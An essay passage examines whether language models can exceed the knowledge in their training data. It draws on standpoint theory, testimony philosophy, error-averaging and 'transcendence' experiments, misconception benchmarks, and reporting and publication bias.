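**Cotton** denies that chatbots have standpoints. Cotton argues that marginalised people come to understand their position through lived experience, other people's reactions and critical reflection, whereas a chatbot cannot experience exclusion or resist it. Cotton also argues that chatbots match statistical patterns and do not reason reflectively. This second argument is weaker now, since current models work through long problems and correct their own mistakes. But the first argument does not depend on the second, because a model could reason very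 well and still have no social life of its own.

It is not clear how much a model loses by lacking lived experience. Ramsoomair (2025), in *Pressing Matters*, argues that models need such experience to notice what their data leave out. But Harding points out that Hegel was not a slave when he analysed the master-slave relation from the slave's side, and that Marx and Engels started their theory of class from factory work they did not do. They learned about lives unlike their own, largely by reading and observing. If that was enough for them, a model that has read thousands of first-person accounts of housework might also be able to start from the lives of the people who wrote them. It would still depend on people having written the accounts, and on someone or something prompting it to use them.

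Cotton denies that chatbots have standpoints, but she thinks they have unusual access to evidence. Collins described Black domestic workers as outsiders within white households, whose employers did not bother to hide things from them. Wylie illustrates this with Blanche, the housekeeper in Barbara Neely's mystery novel *Blanche on the Lam*, who uncovers a murder partly because the family talks as if she were not in the room. Cotton argues that people treat chatbots similarly. Because they assume a program cannot judge them, they tell it things they would not tell a doctor or a friend. Cotton cites a 2025 analysis which found that all six of the major developers it examined used people's conversations as data.

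Cotton imagines that chatbots had existed before gay rights. People would have asked them privately about same-sex attraction, and those questions might have shown how common it was while public writing denied it. In this way, human data could contain a truth that a society refuses to state. But Cotton also compares such data to Google Flu Trends, which was meant to track influenza from people's searches and became unreliable after early success. The people who confide in a chatbot are also not a random sample. The companies would get most of the benefits, because they control the records and can decide who studies them.

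Cotton extends the argument to pretraining because about 60% of the tokens in GPT-3's training mix came from Common Crawl, a huge collection of web pages. The comparison is weaker here because many web pages are advertisements, news stories and other writing for the public.

The media scholar **Neuman** (2026) is more optimistic. *Justice After Identity* starts from the philosopher John Rawls's thought experiment about what rules people would choose for society if they did not know whether they would be rich or poor, or what race or sex they would be. Real people cannot forget who they are, but Neuman argues that a language model has no single class, race or biography to forget, and has learned from descriptions of very many. Its moral judgements might therefore approach a "view from everywhere".

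Neuman presents this as a hypothesis and says it is not a claim about moral truth. He also lists less flattering reasons a model might seem impartial. It could be averaging the opinions in its corpus, repeating the views of educated English-speaking professionals, or using the language of fairness because developers rewarded it.

Neuman proposes separating these explanations by giving a model the same choice under different conditions. In one it has no assigned identity, in another it is rich or poor or belongs to a majority or minority, and in a third it does not know who it will be. The third condition has several versions, because uncertainty alone does not determine the right choice. Suppose three equally large groups, which Neuman calls the Orins, Belans and Taves, would have incomes of 2, 10 and 12 under one policy and 5, 6 and 7 under another. Someone with an equal chance of belonging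 to each group would get an average of 8 under the first policy and 6 under the second. By Rawls's principle, which gives priority to the worst-off group, the second policy is better because that group gets 5 instead of 2.

The invented names prevent the model from relying on what it has read about real groups. If its choice changes when the researcher replaces "Orins" with a familiar group but keeps the incomes the same, the model is reacting to the name. Neuman also suggests comparing models before and after fine-tuning to see which stage of training produced the pattern.

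A model that passed these tests would be impartial in one important sense, but it could still have a blind spot, because treating identities consistently does not show that it has all the relevant facts. If the texts in its corpus described care as part of nature, the model might leave unpaid work out of its calculations for every group. Neuman acknowledges that a training corpus is far from representing people equally, since richer and better-connected people produce more text and often also write the descriptions of marginalised groups.

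Murray-Rust and colleagues answer Neuman by arguing that even if human writing covered everything, no model learns from all of it. Developers take a sample, filter it, hire particular raters, write instructions and sell the result to companies that add their own instructions. The user's questions then steer the model further. Murray-Rust and colleagues call the supposed view from everywhere "a *somewhere* that has forgotten its address" because each of these steps adds a layer to the model's particular position.

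A layer can change a model's position without anyone intending it. The makers of C4, a widely used corpus, filtered out web pages to remove harmful content, but they also removed text in African-American English and text about LGBTQ people. Other layers are harder to inspect because companies rarely publish their system prompts, the standing instructions they give their models.

Murray-Rust and colleagues prefer to discuss a model's position rather than its bias. A bias is a deviation from a standard, and for a poem or a piece of advice there is often no agreed standard. Their preference is reasonable for much of what people ask models to do, but less so for factual questions. If a model's answer is that housework takes two hours a week and diaries show twenty, the answer deviates from a standard that does not depend on anyone's position.

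These accounts overlap more than their labels suggest. Murray-Rust and colleagues admit that models have only read about life, so the "somewhere" they describe is a location rather than an achieved standpoint. They could agree with Cotton that a model has no standpoint of its own. Their real disagreement with Neuman is over how evenly a model draws on human views, and researchers have gathered some evidence on that.

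### Whose opinions models reproduce

In *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (2023), Shibani Santurkar, Esin Durmus and colleagues gave nine language models 1,498 multiple-choice questions from Pew Research Center surveys of American adults. They compared each model's answers with those of the public and of 60 demographic groups, using a score that reflects how far apart the answers are. Suppose a question has four ordered options. Half of a group chooses the first and half the second, while the model always chooses the second. Half of the group's answers would have to move one step out of a possible three to match the model's. The difference is 0.5/3, or about 0.17, which gives a score of 0.83 out of 1.

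The models' answers differed from the American public's about as much as Democrats' answers differ from Republicans' on climate change. Models tuned with human feedback gave answers closer to those of liberal, well-educated and well-off people. People over 65 and widowed people were among the groups the models matched worst. Asking a model to answer as a member of a particular group did not remove the mismatch.

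*Which Humans?* (2023), by Mohammad Atari and colleagues, made a similar comparison between countries. The researchers gave ChatGPT questions from the World Values Survey and compared its answers with those of people in 65 nations. The more a country's culture differed from that of the United States, the less its people's answers resembled ChatGPT's, with a correlation of −0.70. The researchers also asked ChatGPT which two of three things belong together, such as shampoo, hair and beard. It answered more like people in Western countries, who more often group hair with beard because both are kinds of hair, than like people elsewhere, who more often group hair with shampoo because one is used on the other.

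Developers have since replaced all these models, so the exact figures are out of date. Later research has also found that a model can agree with the majority and still lose the range of human opinion. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey of the field, describes a test based on the Moral Machine, an experiment that asked people from 230 countries whom a self-driving car should save in an unavoidable crash. Overall, larger language models chose much as people did, but where people were divided the models were almost unanimous. If 60% of people would save one group and a model saves that group every time, its choices match the majority's but hide the disagreement of the other 40%, which a view from everywhere ought to preserve.

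Different models also disagree with one another. MINT Lab's *Language Model Moral Competence* reports on a 2025 study in which Pratik Sachdeva and Tom van Nuenen asked several models to judge everyday conflicts from Reddit. The models' agreement, measured with Krippendorff's alpha, ranged from −0.64 to 0.34. On this scale, 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means no more agreement than chance and negative values mean less than chance. Models that had all reached the same view from everywhere should have agreed far more. The result fits better with the idea that each developer's choices give its models a somewhat different standpoint.

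That place may not be very stable, however. *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (van Nuenen and Sachdeva, 2026) found models' judgements fragile when it rewrote 2,939 Reddit dilemmas without changing the underlying conflict, for example by altering the narrator's point of view or adding a hint that other people took the narrator's side. Murray-Rust and colleagues cite an audit in which the framing of the conversation explained about 90% of the variation in models' answers to a political questionnaire. This supports their claim that conversation is one of the layers, but it also means that the lower layers may fix a model's political position only loosely.

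None of these studies measures whether the models' answers are true, and for many of the questions it is hard to say what the true answer would be. The results still matter for factual knowledge, because how closely a model matches a group's opinions is some indication of how much it has learned from that group's experience. An 80-year-old widow may know things about living alone on a small pension that few people have written down. A model that poorly matches the opinions of people like her may also have learned little of what they know.

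Comparing models can help reveal such gaps when their developers chose different texts and raters, just as having different researchers repeat an experiment can reveal where their values differ. But if all the developers' sources treat the same work as unimportant, their models will probably do so too, and comparing them won't reveal the gap.

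## Errors that cancel and errors that all sources share

Philosophers who study testimony, or what people learn from what others say or write, debate the principle that people cannot give others knowledge they do not have themselves. The principle seems obvious, and if it is right, a model that learns from human writing can know only what some writer already knew. Graham and Bachman (2019), in *Counterexamples to Testimonial Transmission*, call this principle "necessity". They compare relying on an ignorant speaker to asking a friend who is as broke as you are to pay your bar bill.

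The best-known counterexample comes from the philosopher Jennifer Lackey's *Testimonial knowledge and transmission* (1999), and Carter and Nickel quote a later version in *On Testimony and Transmission*. Stella, a fourth-grade teacher, believes on faith that God created humans in their present form. She also accepts that the evidence strongly favours evolution, and she thinks a teacher should present what the evidence supports. So she reads reliable books, prepares careful notes and tells her class that modern humans evolved from *Homo erectus*. The pupils believe her and seem to gain knowledge, although Stella does not believe what she told them and so does not know it.

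The philosopher Paul Faulkner replied that the pupils got their knowledge from the biologists behind Stella's books, who knew that humans evolved even though Stella didn't. A sceptic about language models could similarly argue that a model may learn a truth from a writer who doesn't believe it, but only if someone earlier in the chain knew it.

Peter Graham changed the case to remove the person who already knew. In his version, a creationist teacher who understands fossils finds one on a school trip. The teacher correctly works out that the animal lived on that spot millions of years ago and tells the class, without believing it. If anyone is the first to know this, it is the children. Tyler Burge objected that the knowledge was already there in pieces, spread among the people in the chain. Carter and Nickel then imagined three religious physicists whose faith implies that a certain particle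 does not exist. One detects it and submits a paper, and the other two replicate the result. None of them believes the particle exists, but a student who learns of it from Stella's physics class seems to know that it does.

Lackey's explanation, which Philosophy Now's *Learning from Words* calls the "statement view", is that people learn from a speaker's words and not from the speaker's beliefs. On this view it matters whether the words are reliable, and Stella's are because she would have taught something else if the evidence had pointed elsewhere. The view also fits Robert Audi's objection that Stella's pupils could not gain knowledge from her word alone if she would teach anything her school required, true or false.

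Reliability can also fail when the speaker does know. Graham and Bachman describe a country where the army orders every reporter to announce the president's assassination, whether or not it happens. One reporter refuses, but then sees the president die and reports it. A passer-by picks up that reporter's newspaper by chance. Graham argues that the passer-by does not gain knowledge, because any other paper on the stand would have carried the same story even if the president had lived. A model has a similar problem if it learns about the Earth's shape from one reliable page and thousands of unreliable ones.

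A reader can therefore still learn the truth when writers hold false beliefs. But in all these cases somebody states the truth, whether or not they believe it. In Silver's flat-earth world nobody states it, so a model would have to infer it from something else.

### Measurements that nobody interpreted

Carter and Nickel also describe a father with laryngitis who has his eight-year-old son phone their internet provider. The boy repeats the technician's instructions without understanding them, and the father fixes the connection. People likewise often write down information without seeing what follows from it, as when merchants record distances, sailors record the positions of stars, and clerks record deaths.

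Eliezer Yudkowsky (2023), a writer on the dangers of AI, argued in *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* that predicting such text can take more ability than writing it. His first example is a list of numbers, each followed by its two prime factors. The writer can choose 89 and 97 and multiply them, but a predictor that sees only 8,633 has to find the factors, and with large enough primes no known method would be practical. Predicting the results section of a scientific paper is similar, because the numbers depend on how the experiment turned out and not on what the researchers expected. He quotes Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, as saying that learning to predict text means learning to predict the processes that cast it as a shadow.

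The argument also applies to mistakes. Someone may be able to predict a close friend's mistakes on an arithmetic test without being likely to make them. An actress could perform those mistakes on stage and still be good at arithmetic. So a model that writes falsehoods might have learned that they are false, but training would still reward it for writing them.

Some commenters on Yudkowsky's post objected that it describes what the training task rewards, which is a poor guide to what any particular model will learn. A perfect score would require factoring enormous numbers, and no model comes close to that score. The argument still rules out one reason to expect models to stop at the human level, since prediction keeps rewarding improvement beyond it. Whether a model could discover the Earth's shape from a flat-earther's library depends on which records the library contains.

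Suppose an AI's training data contains two records from noon on midsummer's day. In one town, a vertical pole casts no shadow. In another, 5,000 stadia to the north (a stadium was a Greek unit of a little under 200 metres), the Sun's rays make an angle of 7.2 degrees with the pole. Tradition attributes these figures to Eratosthenes, who calculated the size of the Earth in the third century BC. He assumed that the Earth is a sphere and that the Sun is so far away that its rays arrive parallel. On those assumptions, the arc between the towns is also 7.2 degrees, or one-fiftieth of a circle, so the Earth's circumference is 50 × 5,000, or 250,000 stadia.

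A flat-earther can explain the same records with a nearby Sun directly above the first town. The Sun and the two towns then form a right-angled triangle, and the Sun's height is 5,000 stadia divided by the tangent of 7.2 degrees, or about 39,600 stadia. Ancient Chinese astronomers interpreted shadows this way and calculated the height of the Sun above a flat Earth. Both explanations fit the two records exactly, so repeating the measurements in the same towns would not help anyone choose between them.

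A third record, taken farther north, can distinguish the sphere from the flat Earth. At 25,000 stadia north of the first town, the angle on the sphere would be 25,000/250,000 of a circle, or 36.0 degrees. On the flat Earth, the angle would have a tangent of 25,000/39,600, which makes it about 32.3 degrees. A pole one metre tall would cast a shadow of 73 centimetres on the sphere and 63 on the flat Earth, and a traveller could measure the difference with a piece of string. At 10,000 stadia, the two shadows would differ by only about four millimetres, which a careless measurement could miss.

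Written records can therefore settle a question that none of their authors asked, as long as the possible answers predict different records and the differences are larger than the measurement errors. The authors must also have written down what they saw. If a flat-earth scribe assumed the traveller had made a mistake and changed 36.0 to 32.3, the record would support the false theory. If nobody travelled far enough north and kept a note, even a perfect reasoner could not use the shadows to tell the theories apart.

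The records must also be enough to reject repaired versions of the false theory. A flat-earther could accept the angle of 36 degrees and say that light bends on its way down. They would then need more repairs to explain other evidence, such as ships disappearing hull first or the round shadow on the Moon during an eclipse. A reasoner could reject the flat Earth because, unlike the sphere, it needs a new assumption for each kind of record, but this is a judgement about which theory is better, not a proof.

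Even with good records, a model might not reach the right conclusion. Suppose its corpus includes a long table of noon shadow angles, along with essays that say the Earth is flat. A model that doesn't use the geometry might spread its prediction for the next angle evenly over ten values, for an average penalty of about 2.3. A model that uses the geometry of a sphere and puts 90% on the right value gets a penalty of about 0.1. Training therefore rewards using a round Earth to predict the table and writing "flat" in the essays. The same model could learn to do both, because the prediction task doesn't require the two to be consistent.

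### What averaging can and cannot remove

In most real cases, the sources disagree and some are closer to the truth than others. A reader can do better by combining them, but how much better depends on why the sources are wrong.

Suppose that 100 travellers estimate the height of a tower. They all use measuring rods copied from the same faulty original, which makes every estimate 3 metres too high on average. Each traveller also makes individual mistakes with a standard deviation of 10 metres. In general, if *n* sources share an error *b*, and each has individual error with variance *s*² and a correlation of *r* between any two sources, the mean squared error of their average is:

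*b*² + *s*²(*r* + (1 − *r*)/*n*)

The first term is the shared error, which averaging does not reduce. The second is the variance of the average. It equals the sum of the *n* individual variances of *s*² and the *n*(*n* − 1) covariance terms of *rs*² between pairs of sources, divided by *n*².

For one traveller, the mean squared error is 9 + 100 = 109, so a typical estimate is about 10.4 metres out. If the individual mistakes are independent, *r* is 0 and the average of all 100 estimates has a mean squared error of 9 + 1 = 10, so it is typically about 3.2 metres out. Almost all of the remaining error comes from the faulty rods.

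Now suppose that some travellers glanced at others' notes, and *r* is 0.1. The error of the average is 9 + 100 × (0.1 + 0.9/100) = 19.9, nearly double, even though a correlation of 0.1 would be hard to notice between any two people. Adding a million more travellers would only bring it down to about 19. Correlations can be much larger. On 568 forecasting questions, *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the errors of models from three companies.

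Language models usually choose between answers rather than average numbers, and a setting called temperature affects how they choose. At a temperature of 1, the model picks each token at random according to the probabilities it has learned. Lower temperatures favour the more likely tokens, and near 0 the model almost always picks the most likely one, in effect taking a majority vote among its sources.

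Whether this vote helps depends on how the errors are distributed. Suppose that 20 of 100 sources name a town's founder correctly and the other 80 each give one of 40 wrong names at random. Each wrong name gets about two votes, so the right name easily wins with 20. But if 70 of the sources share a misconception and 30 are correct, a model that samples at a temperature of 1 will repeat the misconception 70% of the time. That rises to 84% at a temperature of 0.5, which squares the two probabilities and rescales them, and to 100% if the model always takes the most common answer.

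A vote can therefore turn a popular misconception into a unanimous one. Human feedback would not correct this if the raters shared the misconception. Combining several models may not help either. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time, and a vote among 15 models was less accurate than the best single model.

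### Models that outperform their sources

When errors cancel, a model can become better than everyone it learned from. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) named this effect in *Transcendence* and demonstrated it in chess. They trained small language models to predict the text of the moves in games from the website Lichess. One model trained only on games by players rated up to 1,000, another up to 1,300 and a third up to 1,500, where a higher rating means a stronger player. They gave the models neither the rules nor a view of the board.

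At a temperature close to 0, the models trained on games by players rated up to 1,000 and 1,300 both reached a rating of about 1,500. Weak players often play sensibly for most of a game and then make one serious mistake. If they make different mistakes, the most common move in any position will usually be reasonable. Zhang and colleagues found that lowering the temperature raised the model's chance of winning by about two percentage points on average, but by more than five in some positions. This suggests much of the improvement came from avoiding blunders at important moments.

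They also proved that a model sampling at a temperature of 1 cannot beat its best source in a simple version of the problem, where every source is equally likely to answer each question. The model's score is then exactly the average of its sources' scores.

The model trained on players rated up to 1,500 did not outperform its sources. Zhang and colleagues measured how much players' moves varied in common positions and found less variety in this group's games. They suggest that a player rated 1,000 plays like a 1,500-rated player who makes random mistakes, but that a player rated 1,500 does not play like an erratic 2,000-rated player. Better players may share weaknesses that a vote cannot remove. Zhang and colleagues say their results show a model removing errors but give no evidence that it can find solutions beyond those of human experts.

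*A Taxonomy of Transcendence* (Abreu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes three ways a model can outperform its sources. The researchers tested each with simulated writers who described a world of invented people and places. Because the world was invented, the models could not have learned about it elsewhere, and the researchers knew which statements were true.

The first way a model can become more accurate than its sources is when their errors cancel, as Zhang and colleagues had found. In the experiment, each writer knew some of the facts and had a false belief in place of each of the others. With 100 writers who were each right about only 20% of the facts, the model answered more than 80% of questions correctly at low temperature. At a temperature of 1, its accuracy stayed close to the writers' 20%. The result depends on the researchers having chosen each writer's false beliefs at random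 and independently. Abreu and colleagues point out that real people who know little about a subject often share the same misconceptions, so their errors rarely meet this condition.

The second way can work even with shared misconceptions, if the people who know about a subject write about it more than others do. Suppose 90 of 100 people believe a myth about contract law and the other 10 are lawyers who know it is false. If everyone writes one page, 90 of the 100 pages repeat the myth. If each lawyer writes 20 pages instead, the correct pages outnumber the wrong ones by 200 to 90. In the experiments, some writers knew only 1% of the facts about their world, but the model came close to perfect accuracy when there were enough of them and they mostly wrote about what they knew. This would not help in Silver's flat-earth world, where there are no experts on the Earth's shape and the people who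 write most about it are as wrong as everyone else.

In the third way, a model combines facts from different writers to reach a conclusion that none of them knew. For example, one writer might know who founded a company and another might know where that person was born, but neither would know where the company's founder was born. Abreu and colleagues trained a model with a billion weights on separate facts like these, along with 80,000 examples of facts that a single writer had combined. It correctly answered 34% of questions that required knowledge from two writers, compared with 20% for a method that relied on shortcuts such as guessing the most common answer. When the model could write out the intermediate step, it got more than 60% right.

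The shadow example also requires a reader to combine facts from different people, such as a merchant's distance and a traveller's angle. But it is harder because the reader must think of a geometry that connects them. Abreu and colleagues acknowledge that their three categories leave out the discovery of new skills.

### A false rule that everyone follows

These experiments do not show what happens when falsehoods form a consistent system, as they do in a society where people believe the Earth is flat. Krestnikov (2026) tested this with mathematics in *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*. The corpus contained 5,000 problems, each appearing once with a correct solution and once with a wrong one. The wrong solutions contained random errors in one version of the corpus and followed a single false rule for each type of problem in the other.

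Krestnikov then measured how much probability a trained model gave to the correct solution, compared with all the wrong solutions that the error generator could have produced. A model that merely reproduced its training data would give the correct solution 50%. When the errors in that data were random, a model with 86 million weights gave the correct solution 59.0%. When the errors followed a consistent false rule, it gave the correct solution 48.8%, or 49.3% when only solutions of equal length were compared. Models with up to three billion weights showed the same pattern, with 54 to 57% against random errors and 49 to 51% against a false rule.

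The models favoured the false rule once it became more common than the truth. When 60% of the solutions followed the false rule, the model favoured the false solution in 72% of pairs, and when 80% did, it favoured the false solution in 90%. Krestnikov also systematically changed Wikipedia articles, such as by replacing every "France" with "Japan". Models trained on equal amounts of original and altered text did not prefer the originals.

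The paper's title refers to the idea that models favor truth because one correct rule takes less space to store than many unrelated errors. Krestnikov no longer considers this explanation established. Two experiments meant to confirm it did not. The correct solution also received more probability (55.6%) than one consistent false rule, and Krestnikov does not know why that rule differed from the others.

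Training on text therefore seems to favour consistency more than truth, at least in models of this size. This is a problem for a model that learns from a society with a well-developed false theory. However, only the correct solutions in Krestnikov's corpora conflicted with the false rules. A flat-Earth theory would also conflict with every accurate record of a shadow made far enough north, and these experiments did not test whether a model would use such evidence.

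### Do current models repeat common misconceptions?

The best-known test of whether models repeat popular misconceptions is TruthfulQA, which Stephanie Lin and colleagues published in 2022. Early results showed that making models larger did not by itself solve the problem. *Judging by the Cover* (Namjoo, Ogasawara and colleagues, 2026) reports that current models come close to the human score on a revised version from 2025, in which they choose between one true and one false answer.

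This improvement may partly reflect how the answers are worded. Namjoo and colleagues built a simple program that uses six features of an answer's wording, such as its length and the number of negative words, without using the question. It chose correctly between true and false answers 68.9% of the time. The number of negative words was the most useful feature, since a true answer about a misconception often begins by denying it. Another group trained a language model to judge the answers without the questions, and it reached 83% accuracy.

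Namjoo and colleagues also wrote 131 new questions in which the false answers had the wording typical of true ones. They used these to test classifiers trained on TruthfulQA to identify true answers from language models' internal representations. One classifier picked the true answer only 26.7% of the time, well below the 50% expected from guessing. When they trained it on a version of TruthfulQA without the most revealing pairs of answers, it scored 45.0%. High scores on the original test are therefore weak evidence that a model can recognise falsehoods in general. TruthfulQA also includes only misconceptions that someone has already corrected, so it cannot be used to detect an error that its writers share.

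Gapminder, a Swedish foundation that promotes the use of statistics, tests whether chatbots share human misconceptions about the world. *Artificial Worldview Benchmark Methodology*, by Zheng, Wollsén and Rosling, describes 365 questions related to the United Nations' development goals, chosen from a larger set that Gapminder had already asked people. Most people get these questions wrong. According to WAB's school library guide *Factfulness, Inquiry & Global Ignorance*, chatbots in early 2025 did far better than people but still had some misconceptions.

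Here models clearly avoid errors that most people make, probably because people who are mistaken about global poverty rarely write about it at length, while statisticians and aid agencies publish a great deal. This is the second route that Abreu and colleagues describe, and it depends on accurate statistics already existing in text.

Propaganda is a harder test, because propagandists create shared errors by publishing the same falsehood in many places. For NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026), reporters worked with NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites, to write 30 questions about false stories from China, Iran and Russia. The stories had first appeared between December 2025 and July 2026. When the questions were put to popular chatbots and search engines, the chatbots did "surprisingly well", although NPR advised more caution with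 the AI summaries that some search engines display above their results. Other sources contradicted these stories, so the test does not show how the chatbots would handle a falsehood that nobody disputes.

Models may do worse on subjects where the correction is less widely published than the myth. In *When Machines Get It Wrong*, Garrido-Merchán and Cirera Tirschtigel (2026) gave 28 statements about autism to 178 people in Spain and to the May 2025 versions of GPT-4, Claude and Gemini. They report error rates of 44.8% for the models and 36.2% for the people. The models did better on myths that scientists have often publicly rejected, such as the claim that screens cause autism. The people did better on claims about feelings and abilities, such as the myth that autistic people have no empathy. About a fifth of the participants were close to someone with autism and could have learned from that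 person what many texts get wrong.

The overall comparison is not very reliable, however. The researchers counted a person as believing a statement only if they rated it at least four out of five, but recorded the models' answers as percentages of agreement. A model that rejected a myth but expressed 30% agreement would therefore add to the models' error rate. The results for individual statements also suggest an average error of about 24% for people, not 36.2%. The difference between types of myth is more interesting than the totals, but it comes from few statements and from models that have since been replaced.

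Health advice raises a larger worry. In BMJ's *Substantial amount of medical information provided by popular chatbots inaccurate and incomplete* (2026), researchers judged half of the answers five chatbots gave to questions with clear scientific evidence to be somewhat or highly problematic. PsyPost's *AI chatbots fail medical misinformation test returning inaccurate and fabricated advice*, which appears to describe the same test, gives the share of highly problematic answers as 19.6%. The chatbots did best on vaccines and cancer, where health agencies and charities have spent years publishing corrections, and worst on nutrition questions, such as whether an all-meat diet is healthy. One would expect this pattern if models do well where experts have written a great deal and badly where enthusiasts and supplement sellers have written more, though not every bad answer repeats a popular belief,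 and some were merely incomplete.

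## What people leave out of writing

A model can also go wrong when everything it learns from is true. In the 1980s, researchers began building Cyc, a database of common-sense knowledge, by hand. *Reporting Bias and Knowledge Acquisition* (Gordon and Van Durme, 2013) recounts that the system once concluded that everyone born before 1900 was famous, because everyone it had information about from that time was famous. Each entry could have been correct, but the conclusion was wrong because the database left out the millions of people who weren't famous.

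Combining sources removes mistakes that differ from one writer to the next, but not omissions that the writers share. Another thousand accurate biographies of famous Victorians would only have given Cyc more support for its conclusion.

### Facts too obvious to mention

Gordon and Van Durme use the term **reporting bias** for the gap between how often things happen and how often people write about them. They measured it in about a trillion words of web text from around 2006. The word "murdered" appeared 2,843,529 times and "exhaled" 168,985 times, although everyone breathes out thousands of times a day and very few people kill anyone. "Was late" appeared about 15 times as often as "was on time". In the United States in 2006, motorcycles crashed 101,474 times and planes 83 times, yet phrases about plane crashes were more than twice as common as those about motorcycle crashes.

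Gordon and Van Durme say the bias arises because people write about what interests them and leave out what they expect others to know already. The philosopher Paul Grice described the second habit as a basic rule of conversation. People are therefore more likely to mention that a man has one leg than that he has two.

A model that predicts text well should reproduce this imbalance in its writing, but it could still answer correctly when asked what usually happens. *Express Your Doubts* (2025) distinguishes the probability a model gives a piece of text from the probability it gives an event when asked. For example, when writing about a coin toss, a model may choose "heads" far more often than "tails", yet correctly answer that each has a 50% chance. *Not quite Sherlock Holmes* (2025) found that models' predictions do not reliably separate impossible events from improbable ones, but a model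 that fails such a test might still tell them apart when asked directly.

People's writing also implies obvious facts that they don't state. Gordon and Van Durme point out that "Both my legs hurt" implies that people normally have two legs, and "I dropped the glass, but it didn't break" implies that dropped glasses often break. People tend to mention exceptions, so a careful reader can often infer what is normal.

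Larger models seem to recover some of these facts. In Google's collection of scanned books, "green banana" is more common than "yellow banana". *The World of an Octopus* (2021) found that early models' answers about the colours of such objects were, on average, further from human judgements than the word counts were. Liu, Eisenschlos and colleagues (2022), in *Do ever larger octopi still amplify reporting biases?*, repeated the test with bigger models. For 198 objects with one typical colour, choosing the colour that most often came before the object's name in the books was right 43.9% of the time, and small models did no better. After five worked examples, the largest versions of OpenAI's GPT-3 and Google's PaLM got 82.3% and 80.8% right. Liu and colleagues could not tell whether the models had inferred the colours from indirect evidence or remembered longer passages that state them outright.

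### What captions leave out

Images can hold information that people leave out of writing. A photograph shows how many people are in a crowd even if nobody counts them. But many models that connect images with language learn from captions, which have gaps too. In *Scale Can't Overcome Pragmatics*, Kamath, Hessel and colleagues (2026) studied LAION, a collection of about two billion captioned web images. They estimated that only 0.1% of its captions describe where one thing is in relation to another, and another 0.1% say that something is absent.

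Kamath and colleagues then tested whether OpenCLIP, a family of models trained on LAION, could identify whether one object was on, under, to the left of or to the right of another. The models scored between 26% and 31%, where guessing would give 25%. More data and larger models did not improve this score or performance on questions about what happens before and after an event. Counting improved, but so slowly that matching people would take an impractical amount of computing.

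Other models show that the weakness is not permanent. OpenAI's o1, from 2024, scored 97.6% on the positions of objects, but only 64.7% on statements about what is absent. OpenAI has not published the model's training data, so outsiders cannot tell whether it improved because of its size or because someone collected the missing information.

Kamath and colleagues showed that people will supply information they usually leave out if asked for it. They gave annotators 100 photographs to describe. Under ordinary instructions, 2% of the captions mentioned that something was absent and 2% mentioned what came before or after the scene. When the researchers asked for these details, the figures rose to 52% and 44%. However, asking for one kind of information did not bring out the others. This method therefore repairs only omissions that someone has already noticed, so it cannot correct blind spots.

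### Languages with little writing online

A fact that goes unmentioned in one language may appear in another. People from different cultures describe different features of the same picture, and earlier researchers improved a model's recognition of objects by adding captions translated into English from other languages. But Kamath and colleagues found that this model scored 23.3% on counting, compared with 43.4% for a similar model trained only on English captions. They concluded that speakers of every language leave out the same kinds of detail. Adding more languages therefore can't supply those details.

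Translation also needs source text, and many of the world's roughly 7,000 languages have hardly any online. *SemEval-2026 Task 7* (2026) is a competition on everyday knowledge across languages and cultures, such as what people eat and how they celebrate. It follows a 2024 test called BLEnD, which covered 16 countries and regions. On BLEnD, GPT-4 and other models of the time did much better on cultures with a large online presence. They answered questions about a local culture better in the local language if that language had plenty of text, but better in English if it had little. When they did better in English, the models were probably relying on what foreigners, or the few local people who publish in English, had written about the place.

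### Gaps in the scientific record

Scientists write down far more than most people do, but they tend not to publish studies that find no effect. Franco, Malhotra and Simonovits (2014), in *Publication bias in the social sciences*, followed 221 survey experiments funded by one American programme, which required samples large enough to detect the effects they were testing for. EASE's *Publication bias in social sciences* (2014), a summary for science editors, reports that 20% of the studies with null results appeared in print, compared with about 60% of those with strong results.

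Suppose that 100 teams look for an effect, and 40 find a strong one while 60 find nothing. If 60% of the strong results and 20% of the null results were published, 24 positive studies and 12 null ones would appear in print. Two thirds of the published studies would report an effect that only 40% of the teams found, even if every paper were honest.

Lee (2026), in *LLMs Have Made Failure Worth Publishing*, cites the finding that researchers never wrote up about two thirds of the null results, so a model could not learn about them even from unpublished drafts. Lee argues that models inherit the literature's bias towards success, but does not test this. Chauhan (2026), in *Dead Science Walking*, roughly calculates that an AI system that retrieves papers, proposes hypotheses and evaluates them could about double the distortion, but does not measure this in any system.

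*Evaluating LLMs as Human Surrogates in Controlled Experiments* (2026) describes the closest evidence, a set of replications by Cui and colleagues in which GPT-4 took the place of the human participants in dozens of psychology experiments. GPT-4 reproduced between 73% and 81% of the main published effects. But models often gave larger effects than people had, and sometimes gave significant results where the original study had found none. This might happen because a model was trained mostly on reports of successful experiments, or because its answers vary less than people's. Researchers usually measure the size of an effect relative to the spread of the answers, so less variation makes the measured effect larger.

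Other facts are missing because scientists never looked for them. *Large-scale investigation of the reasons why potentially important genes are ignored* (Stoeger, Gerlach and colleagues, 2018) reports that 5% of human protein-coding genes account for half of the publications on them. The 16% of genes that scientists had written about by 1991 still accounted for 49% of the literature in 2015. The most studied genes were three to five times as likely as the least studied to show signs of medical or biological importance, but they received about 13 times as much attention. Stoeger and colleagues could predict much of the attention a gene received from properties such as its length and how much protein cells make from it, which affected how easily scientists could study it with older methods.

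Modern experiments can measure nearly all genes at once, but researchers don't write about most of the results. *Understudied genes are lost in a leaky pipeline* (Richardson, Tejedor Navarro and colleagues, 2024) examined 148 studies of gene activity. The studies detected changes in 18,295 genes, but their titles and abstracts named only 161, most of them already well studied. The full results are in public data repositories. A model that learned only from the abstracts would miss them unless it could also download and analyse the data.

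*SciHorizon-Gene* (Huang, Long and colleagues, 2026) tested 27 models, including GPT-5, and found them substantially more accurate about well-studied genes than about genes with few publications. Part of the difference may come from the genes' names, since well-studied genes often have names that hint at what they do, while the little-studied genes in this test had only provisional codes. *Survey and Improvement Strategies for Gene Prioritization with Large Language Models* (2025) found a similar pattern when models ranked the genes that might explain a patient's disease. The models tended to rank genes higher if they had more entries in a public database of genetic variants, though some genes may have more entries because they cause more disease.

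Huang and colleagues also asked questions for which the databases recorded no answer. Newer and larger models were generally better at choosing "no right answer", which at least shows users that something is missing. Giving the models relevant abstracts did not reliably improve their answers about what genes do, and with them the models named fewer of the correct functions.

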